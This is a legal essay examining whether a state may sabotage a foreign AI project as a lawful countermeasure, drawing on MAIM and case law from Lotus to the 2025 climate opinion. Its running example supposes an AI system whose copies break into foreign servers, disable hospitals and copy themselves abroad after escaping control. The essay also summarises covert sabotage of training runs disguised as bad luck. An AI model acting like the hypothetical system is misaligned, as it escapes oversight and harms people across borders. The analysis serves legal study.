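# Does building dangerous AI breach international law in a way that would permit countermeasures?

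## What a countermeasure is and what State B would have to prove

International law has no police force, so when one state violates another's rights, the injured state mostly has to enforce them itself. One tool for this is the countermeasure, a non-forcible act that would normally be unlawful but that the law excuses because it responds to the other state's prior wrongful act and aims to make that state comply. In a traditional example, a government suspends trade or investment rights that a treaty obliges it to grant, and restores them once the other government complies.

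A newer question is whether the same excuse could cover sabotage of an AI project. Suppose a company in State A is building an AI system that the government of State B believes could cause a disaster far beyond State A's borders. May State B disable the company's data center with a cyber operation as a countermeasure?

State B needs a legal excuse, because an operation like this would probably be unlawful without one. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, discusses the ransomware attacks that paralysed Costa Rica's customs, payroll and health systems in 2022, and concludes that they likely broke the rule against intervening in another state's affairs if a state was behind them. A government that disabled a major foreign data center would invite a similar charge. But Dias also thinks Costa Rica could have responded in kind against a responsible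 state, for instance by trying to disable the servers that launched the ransomware. So disabling computers abroad can be a countermeasure, but only in response to a breach of international law, and State B would have to argue that State A's AI program is such a breach.

### The proposal to sabotage rival AI projects

The question comes up because some prominent people expect states to disable rivals' AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the leading AI powers already live under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a term modeled on the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In their view, a state racing to build it would endanger every other state if it lost control of the result, and would have its rivals at its mercy if it kept control. Because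 their survival is at stake either way, the rivals will disable the project before it finishes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that every government can work this out in advance, so none will make an open bid for dominance, and the resulting standoff will postpone superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage would be fairly easy. Building a data center deep underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal insiders.

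Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible attacks by severity, starting with espionage. Next is covert sabotage, which includes stealing model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system), quietly degrading training runs, and making chips fail more often. Then come overt cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, physical attacks on the same targets, and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and they want states to improve their cyber options to avoid them. A countermeasure may never involve force, which rules out physical attacks and wider hostilities, and espionage raises separate legal questions. That leaves cyber sabotage, provided its effects do not amount to force, as wrecking a power plant might.

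The chapter on MAIM does not address whether any of this would be lawful. Under MAIM, any rival's belief that a project's risk is unacceptable is enough to trigger sabotage, and the state should expect to lose the project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, come closer to a legal justification. Replying to critics, among them the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues, who had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", they argue that the bid for dominance is the coercive act. They also argue that other states could treat the bid as an act of war, that sabotage would then be self-defence, and that norms will adapt as governments grasp the stakes.

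None of this makes a case for a countermeasure, and parts of it count against one. Self-defence is a different excuse with its own conditions. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, whereas a countermeasure responds to a rule the target has already broken. They also grant that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, and predicting that norms will come to allow sabotage comes close to admitting that they do not allow it now.

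As a matter of strategy, a threat may deter whether or not carrying it out would be lawful. But if State B carries out the threat and its legal excuse fails, State B becomes the wrongdoer. It then owes State A reparation, and State A may take countermeasures of its own.

### Where the rules come from

States are bound by the treaties they sign and by customary international law, the unwritten law that forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required. General principles of law can also bind them, and so can their own promises. In 1974 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, treated France's public undertaking to stop atmospheric nuclear tests as binding.

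Lawyers divide the resulting rules into primary rules, which set out what states must do, and secondary rules, which determine when a breach exists and what follows from it. The standard text of the secondary rules is the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), known as the ILC Articles. The Commission, a UN body of 34 legal experts, gives its reasons for each article in *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001).

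The Articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them in December 2001. But much of their content binds states as custom, including the basic right of an injured state to take countermeasures. The detailed conditions are less settled. According to Dias, the United States told the Commission that the conditions other than necessity and proportionality were "far from clear". Some developing countries objected to countermeasures altogether, arguing that they favour powerful states over weak ones. The same objection readily applies to AI sabotage, which few governments have the means to attempt.

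The International Law Commission (ILC) deliberately left primary rules out of its Articles, so they neither forbid nor permit building dangerous AI. State B has to find its rule elsewhere and then apply the Articles to it. Five of the Articles matter most at the start.

Article 1 makes a state responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits. Article 2 defines such an act as an action or omission that international law attributes to the state and that breaches one of its international obligations. Omissions matter here because State B will often be complaining about something State A failed to do. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the ICJ held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and did not warn other states.

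Article 2 does not mention damage or an intention to harm, so whether a breach requires either depends on the primary rule. A state that promises by treaty to enact a uniform law and does not is in breach even if nobody can show a loss. This could help State B, which would prefer not to wait for damage, but only if it can find a primary rule that applies to AI and does not require damage.

Under Article 12, a state breaches an obligation when its conduct does not match what the obligation requires. This applies to any obligation "regardless of its origin or character", so a customary duty counts as much as a treaty duty.

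Under Article 22, a lawful countermeasure is not wrongful toward the state that provoked it, even if it would otherwise breach an obligation owed to that state. Under Article 49, only an injured state may take countermeasures. It may take them only against the state responsible for the wrongful act, and only to induce that state to stop the breach and repair the harm, not to punish it.

A countermeasure can suspend a different obligation from the one that was breached. State B could, for example, respond to an AI-related breach by suspending a trade obligation. But the Commission thinks a countermeasure is more likely to be necessary and proportionate when it concerns the same obligation or a closely related one.

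Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with countermeasures:

- Retorsion is unfriendly conduct that breaks no obligation, such as withdrawing voluntary aid or restricting chip exports where no treaty protects them, so it needs no excuse.
- Necessity excuses a breach that is a state's only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, provided the breach does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation runs or of the international community, and it does not depend on the target having done anything wrong.
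- Self-defence permits a state to answer an armed attack, by force if need be, within the limits of the UN Charter.

### Four things State B would have to prove

Together, the International Law Commission's Articles 2, 42 and 49 require State B to show an obligation that binds State A, conduct attributable to State A, a breach that has already occurred, and its own right to respond. If any of the four is missing, the cyber operation is not a countermeasure, however frightening the AI program may be.

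State B can take a countermeasure on its own assessment, without a court's prior approval. It would have to prove its case only if a tribunal later heard the dispute.

The obligation must have bound State A when the conduct took place. In a nineteenth-century arbitration over American slave ships that British authorities had seized over a period of years, the umpire judged each seizure by the law in force on its date. The early seizures breached Britain's duty to respect foreign property because international law still tolerated the slave trade, but the later ones did not because international law had by then prohibited it. A treaty that restricts advanced AI some years from now would likewise not turn today's training runs into breaches. State A's domestic law does not determine whether there is a breach. A permit from its regulators is no defence if the program breaches an international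 obligation, and a violation of its own AI statute gives State B no claim unless it also breaches international law.

Attribution connects conduct to a state, and a private company's acts are not ordinarily attributed to its government. State B could try to show that the company acted on State A's instructions or under its direction or control, or it could complain instead of the government's own failure to act. The choice affects what State B may target. According to Dias, an injured state may direct countermeasures at a private entity's property where that entity's conduct is attributable to the responsible state. If State A's only fault is poor supervision, the computers belong to a company whose conduct is not attributable to State A. Effects on private parties do not automatically make a countermeasure unlawful, but a strike aimed at that company is harder to present as a measure against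 the state.

There must also actually be a breach. The International Law Commission calls the prior wrongful act a "fundamental prerequisite", and the ICJ applied this condition in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), a dispute about dams on the Danube. A state that wrongly believes there was a breach acts "at its peril". In a 1978 arbitration between France and the United States over air services, the tribunal said that each state establishes for itself its legal situation in relation to others. The Commission warns against reading this as permission to act on a sincere mistake, since the tribunal found that France had in fact breached the agreement. Dias notes suggestions that good faith might mitigate a mistaken state's responsibility, though that would not excuse the state.

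Under MAIM, a rival sabotages a project when it believes the project is too dangerous. The law permits countermeasures only if State A has in fact broken a rule, so State B could be right about the danger and still have no right to take them. Timing is a further difficulty, because under Article 14(3) the breach of an obligation to prevent an event occurs when the event occurs.

Last, State B must have the right to respond, which ordinarily means being an injured state. State B is injured if State A owed the obligation to it individually, or if the breach of a collective obligation specially affected it.

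### Conditions on the operation itself

Even if State B establishes all four points, its countermeasures must meet further conditions. Under Article 52, it must first call on State A to comply, then notify State A of its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice and the offer if it must act urgently to preserve its rights. Under Article 51, the measure must be commensurate with the injury State B has suffered, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights in question. The measure must not impair fundamental human rights, which limits what State B can do if the data center it targets also runs services for hospitals. State B must end the measure once State A has stopped the breach and made good the harm.

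Reversibility is a less strict requirement. Dias reads Article 49 as obliging a state only to prefer a reversible measure when an effective one is available. Taking a data center offline for a week is therefore easier to defend than erasing a model that took months to train.

AI sabotage does not clearly fit Article 49. Under that article, countermeasures are meant to induce the other state to comply, while an attack on a data center stops the activity directly. Dias argues that direct action can itself be a form of inducement, and sometimes the only one that works. That is plausible, since the line between the two is hard to draw in practice, but State B would be relying on a point that Dias treats as arguable.

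The other feature is secrecy. The covert part of the MAIM ladder includes attacks that look like bad luck, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the unpredictability of training runs makes them easier to disguise. A government that believes its chips are faulty is under no pressure to change its conduct. Dias thinks the existing rules are flexible enough to allow covert, rapid and direct responses to unlawful cyber operations. But hiding the technical details of an operation after making a formal demand is different from never telling State A that there was a complaint.

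### Three meanings of "dangerous AI"

Whether State B can find a suitable obligation depends a good deal on what it fears. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three threats, and their legal implications differ.

One scenario is an accident or loss of control, in which the system does things its developers did not intend and cannot stop. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research with no human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at around 100 times human pace, and estimate that even a tenfold overall speedup would compress a decade of progress into a year. They consider loss of control the default outcome of such a process at full speed, though others put the risk much lower. Nobody in State A wants the harm in this scenario, so State B would be accusing State A of carelessness.

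Third parties could also misuse AI. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise, killed 13 people and injured over 5,000 with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could help a similar group engineer a pathogen or attack power grids and water systems. Because a third party chooses to do the damage in these cases, State B must link it to something State A should have done but didn't, such as making the developer protect its model weights from theft.

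The remaining danger is that State A deliberately seeks strategic dominance through a decisive military advantage, and its system works as intended. A duty to take care does not help State B much here, because a perfectly careful State A is just as threatening, perhaps more so. State B would need a rule about what states may seek to achieve, or about threatening one another.

A single program can present all three dangers. MAIM treats loss of control and dominance together because both give rivals a reason to strike. A legal claim must address them separately, because evidence that State A was reckless does not show that it planned to subjugate anyone, or vice versa.

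### One program in five stages

This example follows one AI program over time. The developer is a private company in State A, whose government knows about the project but has neither ordered nor regulated it.

1. Planning without a risk assessment. The company designs a system to automate AI research and secures land, chips and electricity. Neither the company nor the government studies what a failure could do to other countries.
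2. Training. The training run begins. Intelligence reports persuade State B that the finished system will be very hard to control, but nobody outside State A has suffered any harm.
3. Internal use. The company sets the system to work on its own research without releasing it to the public. From State B's side of the border, little has visibly changed.
4. A minor cross-border incident. While pursuing a task, copies of the system break into several servers in State B. A network of clinics loses its booking system for an afternoon before the company shuts the copies down.
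5. A catastrophe. The company loses control. The system disables power and hospitals in State B and several other countries, and many people die.

If State B shares the strategic outlook behind MAIM, it will want to act during training, or during internal use at the latest, when its legal case is hard to make. At the planning stage, State B can complain only about a missing procedure, if any rule required one. During training and internal use, it can point only to a risk, so it must find an obligation that a state breaches merely by allowing a risk to continue. The clinic incident involves actual harm, but the response has to be commensurate with the injury, and a lost afternoon of bookings is a weak justification for shutting down an entire data center. After the catastrophe, State B has clearly been harmed, though it would still have to show what State A did wrong. By then the system may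 have copied itself to data centers in other countries, and disabling the original one might achieve nothing.

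## No rule forbids building powerful AI as such

State A's simplest defence is that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit (the *Lotus* principle), and that no rule prohibits what its company is doing. If that is right, State B's case fails because there is no obligation to breach.

### Where the presumption of freedom comes from

On 2 August 1926, the *Lotus* collided with a Turkish coal ship on the high seas. The Turkish ship sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the ICJ.

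France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule that gave its courts jurisdiction. Turkey replied that its courts had jurisdiction unless a rule took it away. In its 1927 judgment the Permanent Court sided with Turkey. It reasoned that the rules binding states come from their own will, as expressed in treaties or generally accepted usages, so restrictions on their independence cannot "be presumed". It then looked for a rule against the prosecution and found none. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case.

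On this reasoning, State B has to find a rule that prohibits State A's training run, and State A does not have to show that anyone permitted it.

The popular version of the principle, that everything not prohibited is permitted, goes further than the judgment. *Leviathan below Kosovo* (2010), a post on a legal blog, traces that wording to Judge Loder, who dissented. The case was about which courts could try a ship's officer, and in the agreement that sent it to the Permanent Court, the parties had asked which principles Turkey had violated. The Court was not asked whether a state may run a dangerous activity near its neighbours.

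Another passage in the judgment weakens State B's case. According to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the "first and foremost restriction" on a state is that it may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless a rule permits it. A company training a model in State A is acting within its own country. If State B intervenes there to shut down the company's data center, State B looks much more like the state that needs permission, and it hopes to find that permission in the law of countermeasures.

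*Lotus* does support one response by State B that would need no legal excuse. The Permanent Court accepted that Turkey could treat the offence as committed on the Turkish ship, because the deaths happened there. By the same logic, State B could apply its own criminal law to people in State A whose system broke into State B's clinics, if it obtained custody of them.

### Armaments and the bid for dominance

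In the 1980s the United States supported the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, and was responsible for laying mines in Nicaraguan ports. In 1985 the US Congress made several accusations against Nicaragua, including that its excessive military build-up proved its aggressive intent. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice (1986) considered whether anything in Nicaragua's conduct "might legally warrant counter-measures by the United States". State B has nearly the same question about State A's conduct.

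The ICJ called the accusation about the military build-up irrelevant, because no rules limit the level of a sovereign state's armaments except those the state has accepted "by treaty or otherwise". It added that this holds for all states without exception.

Read literally, the holding covers only how many weapons a state has, not what it does with them, and a private company's AI research is not an armament. State A would therefore argue by analogy that if a state may build as many missiles as it likes, an unwritten rule cannot limit a general-purpose technology that also writes software and helps design drugs.

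The analogy works well against a complaint about strategic dominance. State B is then objecting to State A's growing strength, as the United States objected to Nicaragua's army, and it hardly matters whether that strength comes from tanks or software. The military side of a dual-use program, one with both civilian and military uses, gets the same protection.

The analogy to armaments is a poor answer to a complaint about accidents. A state may stockpile as many artillery shells as it wants, but that does not settle whether it may store them so carelessly that the depot destroys a village across the border. Concern about losing control of AI is like a complaint about careless storage, and the *Nicaragua* passage does not address how weapons are stored.

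### The search for a ban on nuclear weapons

The ICJ's opinion on nuclear weapons is the fullest example of a court looking for a prohibition. The UN General Assembly had asked whether the threat or use of these weapons was in any circumstance "permitted". Some governments objected to the word, citing *Lotus* and the *Nicaragua* passage to argue that they needed no permission. Others answered that *Lotus* did not suit modern international law and that the *Nicaragua* passage concerned possessing weapons, not using them.

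The International Court of Justice (1996) declined to settle the argument because the nuclear powers accepted, or did not dispute, that international law restricted them. In practice, though, it proceeded much as the objecting governments wanted. It found no rule that makes a weapon's legality depend on authorization. States make weapons illegal by prohibiting them, so the judges looked for a prohibition.

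The ICJ first considered whether any treaty banned the use of nuclear weapons. Three instruments, from 1899, 1907 and 1925, ban poison or poisonous gas in war, and some states argued that nuclear weapons are a kind of poison. The ICJ disagreed, because states had always understood these texts to cover only weapons whose main effect is to poison or asphyxiate. It noted that states had so far outlawed weapons of mass destruction through specific agreements, such as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Many treaties restricted acquiring, deploying or testing nuclear weapons. The ICJ thought these might foreshadow a general ban on use but did not amount to one.

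The ICJ found no ban in customary law either. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and opponents argued that this showed states believed they were legally bound not to. The nuclear powers replied that they had always reserved the right to use the weapons, and that the circumstances for doing so had fortunately never arisen. Because states were "profoundly divided", the court could not find the shared legal conviction that custom requires. A long series of General Assembly resolutions declaring nuclear weapons illegal did not change its conclusion.

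State B has far less legal support, because AI has no family of treaties comparable to the nuclear ones and no fifty-year record of restraint. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes a race between AI developers that has taken on a "fierce geopolitical dimension" with the arrival of strong Chinese models. Governments that compete to host these programs are not behaving as if the law forbade them. Stretching an existing weapons treaty to cover AI would face the same objection as the poison argument.

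On dominance, State B might argue that the program is itself a threat of force, which the UN Charter prohibits. Some states had argued the same about merely possessing nuclear weapons. In the opinion, the International Court of Justice replied that possession may suggest a readiness to use them, but that whether this amounts to an unlawful threat depends on the use the state has in mind. It would be illegal, for instance, to threaten force to make another state follow a particular political or economic path. So State B would need evidence of what State A intends, such as an ultimatum backed by the new system, and not just evidence of what the system could do.

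### Two replies to State A

Some dispute that the absence of a prohibition settles the matter. In 2010 the ICJ advised the General Assembly on whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was "in accordance with international law", but it considered only whether any rule had prohibited the declaration. Another blog post, *Not liking Lotus in Kosovo* (2010), notes that the main opinion never cites *Lotus* and that Bruno Simma's is the only one of the judges' separate opinions to discuss it.

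In *Declaration of Judge Simma* (2010), Simma agreed with the answer but called the approach behind it an "old, tired view of international law". He objected that it gives every act that isn't prohibited "the same colour of legality", though such acts can range from tolerated to desirable. He added that international law can be deliberately silent, and that an act it merely tolerates can be "not illegal" without being "legal".

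This criticism is reasonable, but it does little for State B. If the law merely tolerates building dangerous AI, State A can no longer claim that international law endorses its program or that other states owe it help in completing it. But an act that is "not illegal" is still not a breach, so it would not entitle State B to take countermeasures.

The better reply accepts *Lotus* but argues that a rule can prohibit an activity without naming it. Criminal codes, for example, prohibit murder without listing every possible weapon. Under the *Lotus* judgment itself, restrictions can come from generally accepted usages as well as treaties, and those usages can also cover broad categories of conduct.

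The International Court of Justice's opinion on nuclear weapons shows that general rules can restrict a weapon that no treaty bans as such. The judges found no specific ban and turned to the general law of armed conflict, which requires, for example, that armies distinguish civilians from combatants. They concluded that using nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to those rules, according to the court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996). They could not say whether this also held in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

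The same opinion recognised a general obligation on states to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. This is one form of the duty not to harm other states, which is the most promising general rule for State B, though it is disputed whether that duty covers AI at all. State A's defence does establish that a general rule limits how a state may carry out an activity and seldom forbids it altogether. A state that breaches a duty of care by running an AI program recklessly can cure the breach by running the program carefully.

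### Treaties and accords that mention AI

State B might not need the general rules if an existing agreement already restricted AI development. The obvious candidate is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which Druzin and colleagues describe as the first legally binding international treaty on the risks of AI. The Council, a European human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted the text in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all signed on the first day, but a state must also ratify the convention to become a party.

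The convention aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Druzin and colleagues note that it does not specifically address existential risk. Its exclusions also leave out much of what worries State B. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing or a similar activity could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

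In the running example, the research exclusion would probably cover the planning and training stages. Internal use is harder to classify, since a company that uses its own system has arguably made it available for use. If copies of the system escaped during a test, the exception for risky testing might apply. Even if the convention applied, State B could only complain that State A had neglected its duties to protect rights, because no article prohibits building the system.

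The Biological Weapons Convention is stricter but narrower. Its parties promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and to prohibit and prevent anyone in their territory from doing so. State A would breach the convention if it used an AI system to design a pathogen for use as a weapon, just as it would if its scientists did the work by hand. If a cult in State A built such a weapon with a chatbot's help, the question would be whether the government had done enough to prevent it. But a model that could help someone design a pathogen is not itself a biological weapon, and most of what it contains has peaceful uses.

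UN resolutions on AI give State B even less support. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which called on states to refrain from using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. It covers only civilian AI, and its wording is about use. Assembly resolutions on such subjects are also only recommendations. A resolution can be evidence of what states believe the law is, but this one urges good practice and does not declare that developing powerful AI is unlawful.

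Recent government action on superintelligence has not created the kind of obligation State B needs. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and the other signatories are companies. A company that ignored it would not breach international law, and no foreign government is a party to it that could complain.

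According to Axios (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, the two governments agreed in 2026 to hold a dialogue on superintelligence. This agreement is at least between states, but an agreement to talk about AI does not limit who may build it. The American announcement also included a channel for AI incidents. If one government failed to use the channel after an accident, the other might have a grievance, and perhaps a legal one if the arrangement turned out to be binding.

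### When a leader's promise binds the state

State B might also look for a binding promise by State A, like the one France made in 1974 to stop atmospheric nuclear tests. Australia and New Zealand had sued France over its tests in the South Pacific. France did not take part in the proceedings, but its officials kept talking about the tests in public.

In June 1974 the French embassy in Wellington told New Zealand that the coming tests would be the last of their type "in the normal course of events". New Zealand thought this qualification left France room to test again. In July the French president said at a press conference that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last. In October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and he agreed that he had left out the qualification when somebody pointed it out.

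The International Court of Justice (1974) held that these statements together bound France. A public declaration creates a legal obligation if the state intends to be bound by it. It may be oral or written, and no other state has to accept it or give anything in return. France had always maintained that its tests were lawful, but the ICJ said the promise was binding regardless. *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the judgments, notes that the ICJ thereby avoided deciding whether the tests themselves were illegal.

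This may help State B, since a promise could supply the missing rule even if *Lotus* is right about everything else. But the ICJ also said that statements limiting a state's freedom should be interpreted narrowly, and in *Nicaragua* it found that a pledge had no legal force. Before taking power in 1979, the new Nicaraguan leadership had told the Organization of American States of its plans for a peaceful transition and respect for human rights, and it later planned free elections. The court called this an "essentially political pledge". It added that even if the pledge had been binding, Nicaragua had made it to the organisation and not to the United States, which therefore had no standing to enforce it.

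Most of what leaders say about AI resembles the Nicaraguan pledge more than the French one. Druzin and colleagues recall that Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the General Assembly in 2023 that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". This was a very public setting, and the French foreign minister had also used it to announce his country's move to underground tests. But Dowden named a priority for the world without saying that Britain would stop doing anything.

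A binding pledge would have to be much more specific. If State A's president announced to the world that no company in the country would train a system able to automate AI research before an international inspection, and ministers repeated this without qualification, State B could plausibly argue that training such a system broke the promise. A pledge by a company's chief executive would not bind State A, because the executive speaks only for the company. The president could avoid being bound by saying "we intend to" or by calling the commitment voluntary.

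### How a treaty could make development itself a breach

A treaty written for the purpose would be a more dependable source of obligation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft text for governments that want to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Its drafters call their numerical thresholds guesses that need further study, and think governments might settle such details outside the main agreement, as they did with inspections under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

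Suppose State A and State B join a simple agreement of this kind, which caps the computing power that anyone may use to train a single system. Each state promises that nobody in its territory will exceed the cap. If State A's company then exceeds it, State A is immediately in breach, during the second of the five stages, even though no one outside its borders has suffered any harm. State B does not have to prove that the system is dangerous or that State A was careless, and it does not matter that the company is private, because State A promised a result. State B could establish the breach by showing how much computing power the company used, without settling the difficult scientific dispute about loss of control.

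How early State B could claim a breach depends largely on which activity the treaty bans. The nuclear treaties that the ICJ reviewed in 1996 variously restrict manufacture, possession, deployment and testing, while the Biological Weapons Convention applies earlier, to development. A ban on deploying superintelligence would not be breached until the third stage or later, and the parties would have to argue about whether internal use is deployment. A ban on training would be breached earlier. A ban on preparing to train could apply at the planning stage, but it would be vaguer, so State A could more easily dispute a breach.

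Even if the breach is established, State B might not be free to respond alone. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice observed that where treaties protect human rights, they do so through their own monitoring arrangements. State A could argue the same about an AI treaty with its own inspectors and dispute procedure, and insist that State B go to them first. Drafters of such a treaty would do well to state whether parties keep the right to take countermeasures, and when they may use it.

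The larger obstacle is that treaties bind only the states that join them. A government determined to build superintelligence has a strong reason to stay out of a treaty banning it. Unless the ban became customary international law, State A could refuse to sign and keep relying on *Lotus*.

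## Whether the duty not to harm other states covers AI

No rule bans powerful AI as such and no existing treaty fits, so State B's strongest argument is the no-harm rule, which requires a state not to let activities in its territory cause significant harm to other states. Lawyers usually trace this rule to two cases from the 1930s and 1940s, one about sulphur fumes and one about naval mines, but both decided less than people often suppose.

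### Fumes from the smelter at Trail

In 1906 a private Canadian company took over a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. It later added two chimneys 409 feet high, and by 1930 the plant was releasing 300 to 350 tons of sulphur a day. Fumes drifted down the Columbia valley into Washington State and damaged crops and timber. The company settled with some of the farmers who complained until 1928, when local residents formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent.

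By then the US government had taken up the complaint. A joint commission of the two countries assessed the damage up to the start of 1932 at $350,000, but the fumes continued. In 1935 the governments signed a convention in which Canada agreed to pay that sum and both agreed to let a tribunal decide the remaining questions. The tribunal made two awards, which the United Nations reprinted as *Trail smelter case*.

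In the 1938 award, the tribunal gave the United States another $78,000 for damage up to October 1937, $16,000 for timber land and the rest for farms and other land. It gave nothing for livestock or for property in the nearby town of Northport, because the United States had not proved those claims. It also rejected a claim for local businesses whose customers had become poorer, calling such losses "too indirect, remote, and uncertain". According to a United Nations summary, the joint commission had likewise refused in 1931 to compensate business people for lost trade or professionals for lost clients.

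In a famous passage of its 1941 award, the tribunal wrote that no state has the right to use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes to another state's territory or to people and property there. This applies only when the case is of "serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. The tribunal found no new damage since 1937, but it still ordered the smelter to avoid causing any and imposed permanent controls on how it operated. It did not close the plant. In 1938 it had predicted that controls tied to the weather would prevent significant damage without unreasonably restricting output.

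No treaty had forbidden the Trail smelter's fumes, but in the 1935 convention Canada had accepted responsibility for the damage, so the tribunal did not need to decide whether Canada had broken international law. In 1938 it expressly left open whether the fumes violated American sovereignty "independently of the Convention". Later writers still often treat the case as a general ruling on pollution. One encyclopedia entry, *Trail Smelter Arbitration*, calls it the first decision to recognise international liability for damage to another nation even without a treaty obligation to prevent it.

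The convention also required the tribunal to apply American law alongside international law and to seek a solution just to everyone concerned. The 1941 principle therefore rests on both legal systems, and it is hard to know how far the tribunal would have gone on international law alone. Even the tribunal's power to regulate the smelter came from the convention. State B can cite the principle from *Trail Smelter*, but it has no agreement with State A that provides the kind of consent that made that case easy.

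### Mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 four British warships were sailing north through the Corfu Channel, close to the Albanian coast, when the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine. The *Volage* towed it and struck another mine. The explosions killed 44 men and injured 42. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines there.

Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. Its main theory was that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's connivance, and its chief witness was a former Yugoslav naval officer who said he had seen the ships loading mines. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice found this evidence too weak for so grave a charge and treated the minelayers as unknown. It also refused to assume that Albania knew about the mines merely because they were in Albanian waters. But a state that controls its territory also controls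 most of the evidence, so the court let Britain prove Albania's knowledge by inference, as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

Albania had been watching the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. The nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore, and the court's experts thought the minelayers must have spent at least two hours in the area. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts tested a blacked-out motor vessel off an Albanian lookout post, and observers there could see and hear it clearly. The ICJ concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

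Albania should therefore have told shipping about the minefield and warned the British squadron. A lookout had reported the ships almost two hours before the first explosion, but the authorities did nothing. The ICJ based the duty to warn on three principles rather than a treaty: elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

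Later courts and writers have relied heavily on those last words. The dispute was mostly about facts, because Albania's lawyer conceded that his government would be responsible if it had learned of the minelaying in time to warn ships. According to the International Court of Justice's summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the judges found Albania responsible by eleven votes to five. A contemporary comment, *Corfu Channel Case*, notes that the Soviet judge, Krylov, dissented on the duty to warn.

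Albania also knew that a minefield existed, not just that somebody might lay one. *Corfu Channel* is therefore most useful to State B late in the running example. If State A learns that copies of the AI system have escaped and are moving through State B's hospital networks, it is in much the same position as Albania and should issue a warning. It would probably not matter whether a human was directing the copies, since the ICJ held Albania responsible without finding out who laid the mines. During training, though, State A knows only that something might go wrong.

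Britain's response to the mines is also relevant to State B. The Royal Navy swept the channel against Albania's wishes, and Britain defended this as intervention and self-help. The International Court of Justice held unanimously that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania had wrongly failed to warn the ships.

### What the 2025 climate opinion added

The ICJ returned to the duty in its climate opinion. Law students began the campaign for the opinion, and Vanuatu and other small island states carried it through the United Nations (Foster, *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, 2025). On 29 March 2023 the General Assembly asked the court what international law obliges states to do to protect the climate from greenhouse gases, and what legal consequences follow when states cause significant harm. The judges answered unanimously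 on 23 July 2025 (*Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). Foster notes that advisory opinions are not binding but often clarify binding law.

The ICJ found that customary law obliges every state to prevent significant harm to the environment, whether or not it has joined the climate treaties. The state must take reasonable care, using the means at its disposal, to stop activities in its territory from causing such harm. A state that takes this care does not breach the duty if harm still occurs.

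The court said it had derived this duty from a more general no-harm principle, and cited *Corfu Channel*. That remark is slightly weaker than it looks, because it comes in a sentence about what most governments had argued. But Foster notes, in a working paper with the same title as her article, that the court later cited *Trail Smelter* and *Corfu Channel* together in support of the duty.

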